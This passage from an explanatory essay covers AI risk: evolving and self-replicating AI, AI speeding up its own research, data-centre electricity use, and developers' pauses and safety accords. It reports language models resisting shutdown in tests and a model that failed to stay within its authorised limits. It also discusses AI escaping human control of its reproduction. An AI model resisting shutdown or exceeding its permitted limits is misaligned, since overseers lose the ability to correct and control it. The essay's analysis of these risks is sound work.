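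In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that developers can give AI systems conditional goals, such as doing a task only while they are running and always accepting further instructions. A chess program does not resist being switched off just before it wins. Several language models resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests, although clear instructions removed most or all of the resistance, so Boudry's claim that current models are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong.

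Domestication also protects the breeder better than it protects anyone else. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of mammal mass. Cattle are docile and farmers control their reproduction, yet cattle have displaced wild animals over much of the world because farmers kept raising more of them. Similarly, perfectly obedient AI systems could take over land and energy if their owners kept ordering more of them, which would leave people with no share in those systems in much the same position as the wild animals.

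The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolving AI in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems spread in open environments without human control. They think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it was as intelligent as a human.

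Evolving AI could adapt much faster than animals do. A bacterium may pick up a useful gene from another species by chance, but an AI system could work out which ability it lacked and look for code that supplied it, according to Stuff's account of the paper. An AI could also pass on its improvements to itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the paper's argument that AI and people already share energy, and that a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive. That would happen only if nothing limited the copying first.

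The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, and Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. They disagree mainly about how close that danger is. Boudry thinks it is further off than the paper suggests.

They also broadly agree on what to do. Boudry says that self-replicating AI should probably be banned, while the paper's abstract, excerpted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controls on replication and selection pressures that discourage deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to arrange among competing companies and states, and harder still for models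 that anyone can download and modify.

### Who does the selecting

The comparison with domestication depends on people choosing which systems survive, not on people creating the new variants. A farmer who lets the wind scatter pollen but decides which seeds to sow is still breeding wheat. Similarly, an AI could write the code for its successor while people decided whether to train and release it. People would lose control of selection if AI systems also chose which experiments to run and which results counted as improvements, and people merely approved their recommendations.

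Anthropic reported in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, so the figure does not mean that Claude chose what to build in a quarter of cases. The measure is also Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, such a large rise in six months suggests that the division of labour is changing quickly.

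Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers from METR and several universities, ask whether AI has begun to speed up its own development enough to keep the process going. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their simplified condition, this happens if

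return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1

The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Efficiency means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. In the data they use, efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.7. The condition therefore becomes

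1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1

so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates showed no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The product in the formula is then about 0.6, so the feedback would fade without more computing power or staff.

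The calculation is not fully independent of Anthropic, because the fourfold figure comes from the company's own survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high, which would strengthen their conclusion. But the 9% gain per point is an average, and they expect the gain to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

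They also suggest that AI may first improve at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. Developers could then make very fast progress in AI research while the wider economy changes much more slowly. That would give people more time to respond to the loss of their jobs, though perhaps less time to check each new model.

Competing developers can keep producing more intelligent systems even if AI adds little to its own improvement, as long as revenue from better models pays for more researchers and computing power. The formula holds both of these inputs fixed, but companies keep adding to them. Cunningham and colleagues also describe this economic feedback but have not yet estimated its strength.

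### How much electricity data centres use

So far this competition takes only a small share of the electricity people need. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of world electricity consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, or just under 3%. Steady growth between those figures would be about 15% a year, which implies roughly 475 terawatt-hours in 2025, or about 1.7% of the total. AI accounts for only part of this electricity, because the figures also include data centres that store photographs or stream films.

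These shares do not measure how much electricity people lose, because power companies can build new plants and other users may get as much as before. The effects are clearer where data centres cluster, as in Ireland. Data centres there used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. When supply cannot keep up, other users may have to pay more or wait longer for a connection.

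The IEA projects that data centres' share of world electricity consumption will double in about six years. If it kept doubling at that rate, data centres would use nearly half the world's electricity by the mid-2050s. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, since cost, opposition or a lack of customers could end the growth much sooner. Data centres' present electricity use doesn't threaten the species' survival, but their future use could within a lifetime if companies kept expanding and nobody added supply or set a limit.

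### Whether developers can slow down

Developers have recently paused work that could have earned them money. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

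OpenAI also gave up a product launch, so it does not always put speed first. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. But they followed incidents or failed tests that could have damaged the companies themselves. A model that attacks outsiders can lead to lawsuits and drive customers away, so delaying it may be good business. Gradual disempowerment would give a developer no such reason to stop, because a developer whose reliable model replaced a million clerks would probably regard it as a success.

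Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows the pressure more directly. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if two companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would pause, however dangerous their models were. Anthropic's partial pause in August shows that it may still do more than its policy requires.

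An agreement between companies could remove that difficulty. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, but neither company can deliver the other two alone.

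On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Five days later, he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, so the companies have little reason to expect stricter rules from him if they ignore the accord.

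In the earlier example of firms with and without human checks, the shift stopped once ignoring the checks brought no advantage. The accord's auditors could help remove that advantage by letting each company see whether the others were keeping their word. But a company that broke its word would face no legal penalty, and its rivals would still have to decide whether to keep theirs despite the disadvantage.
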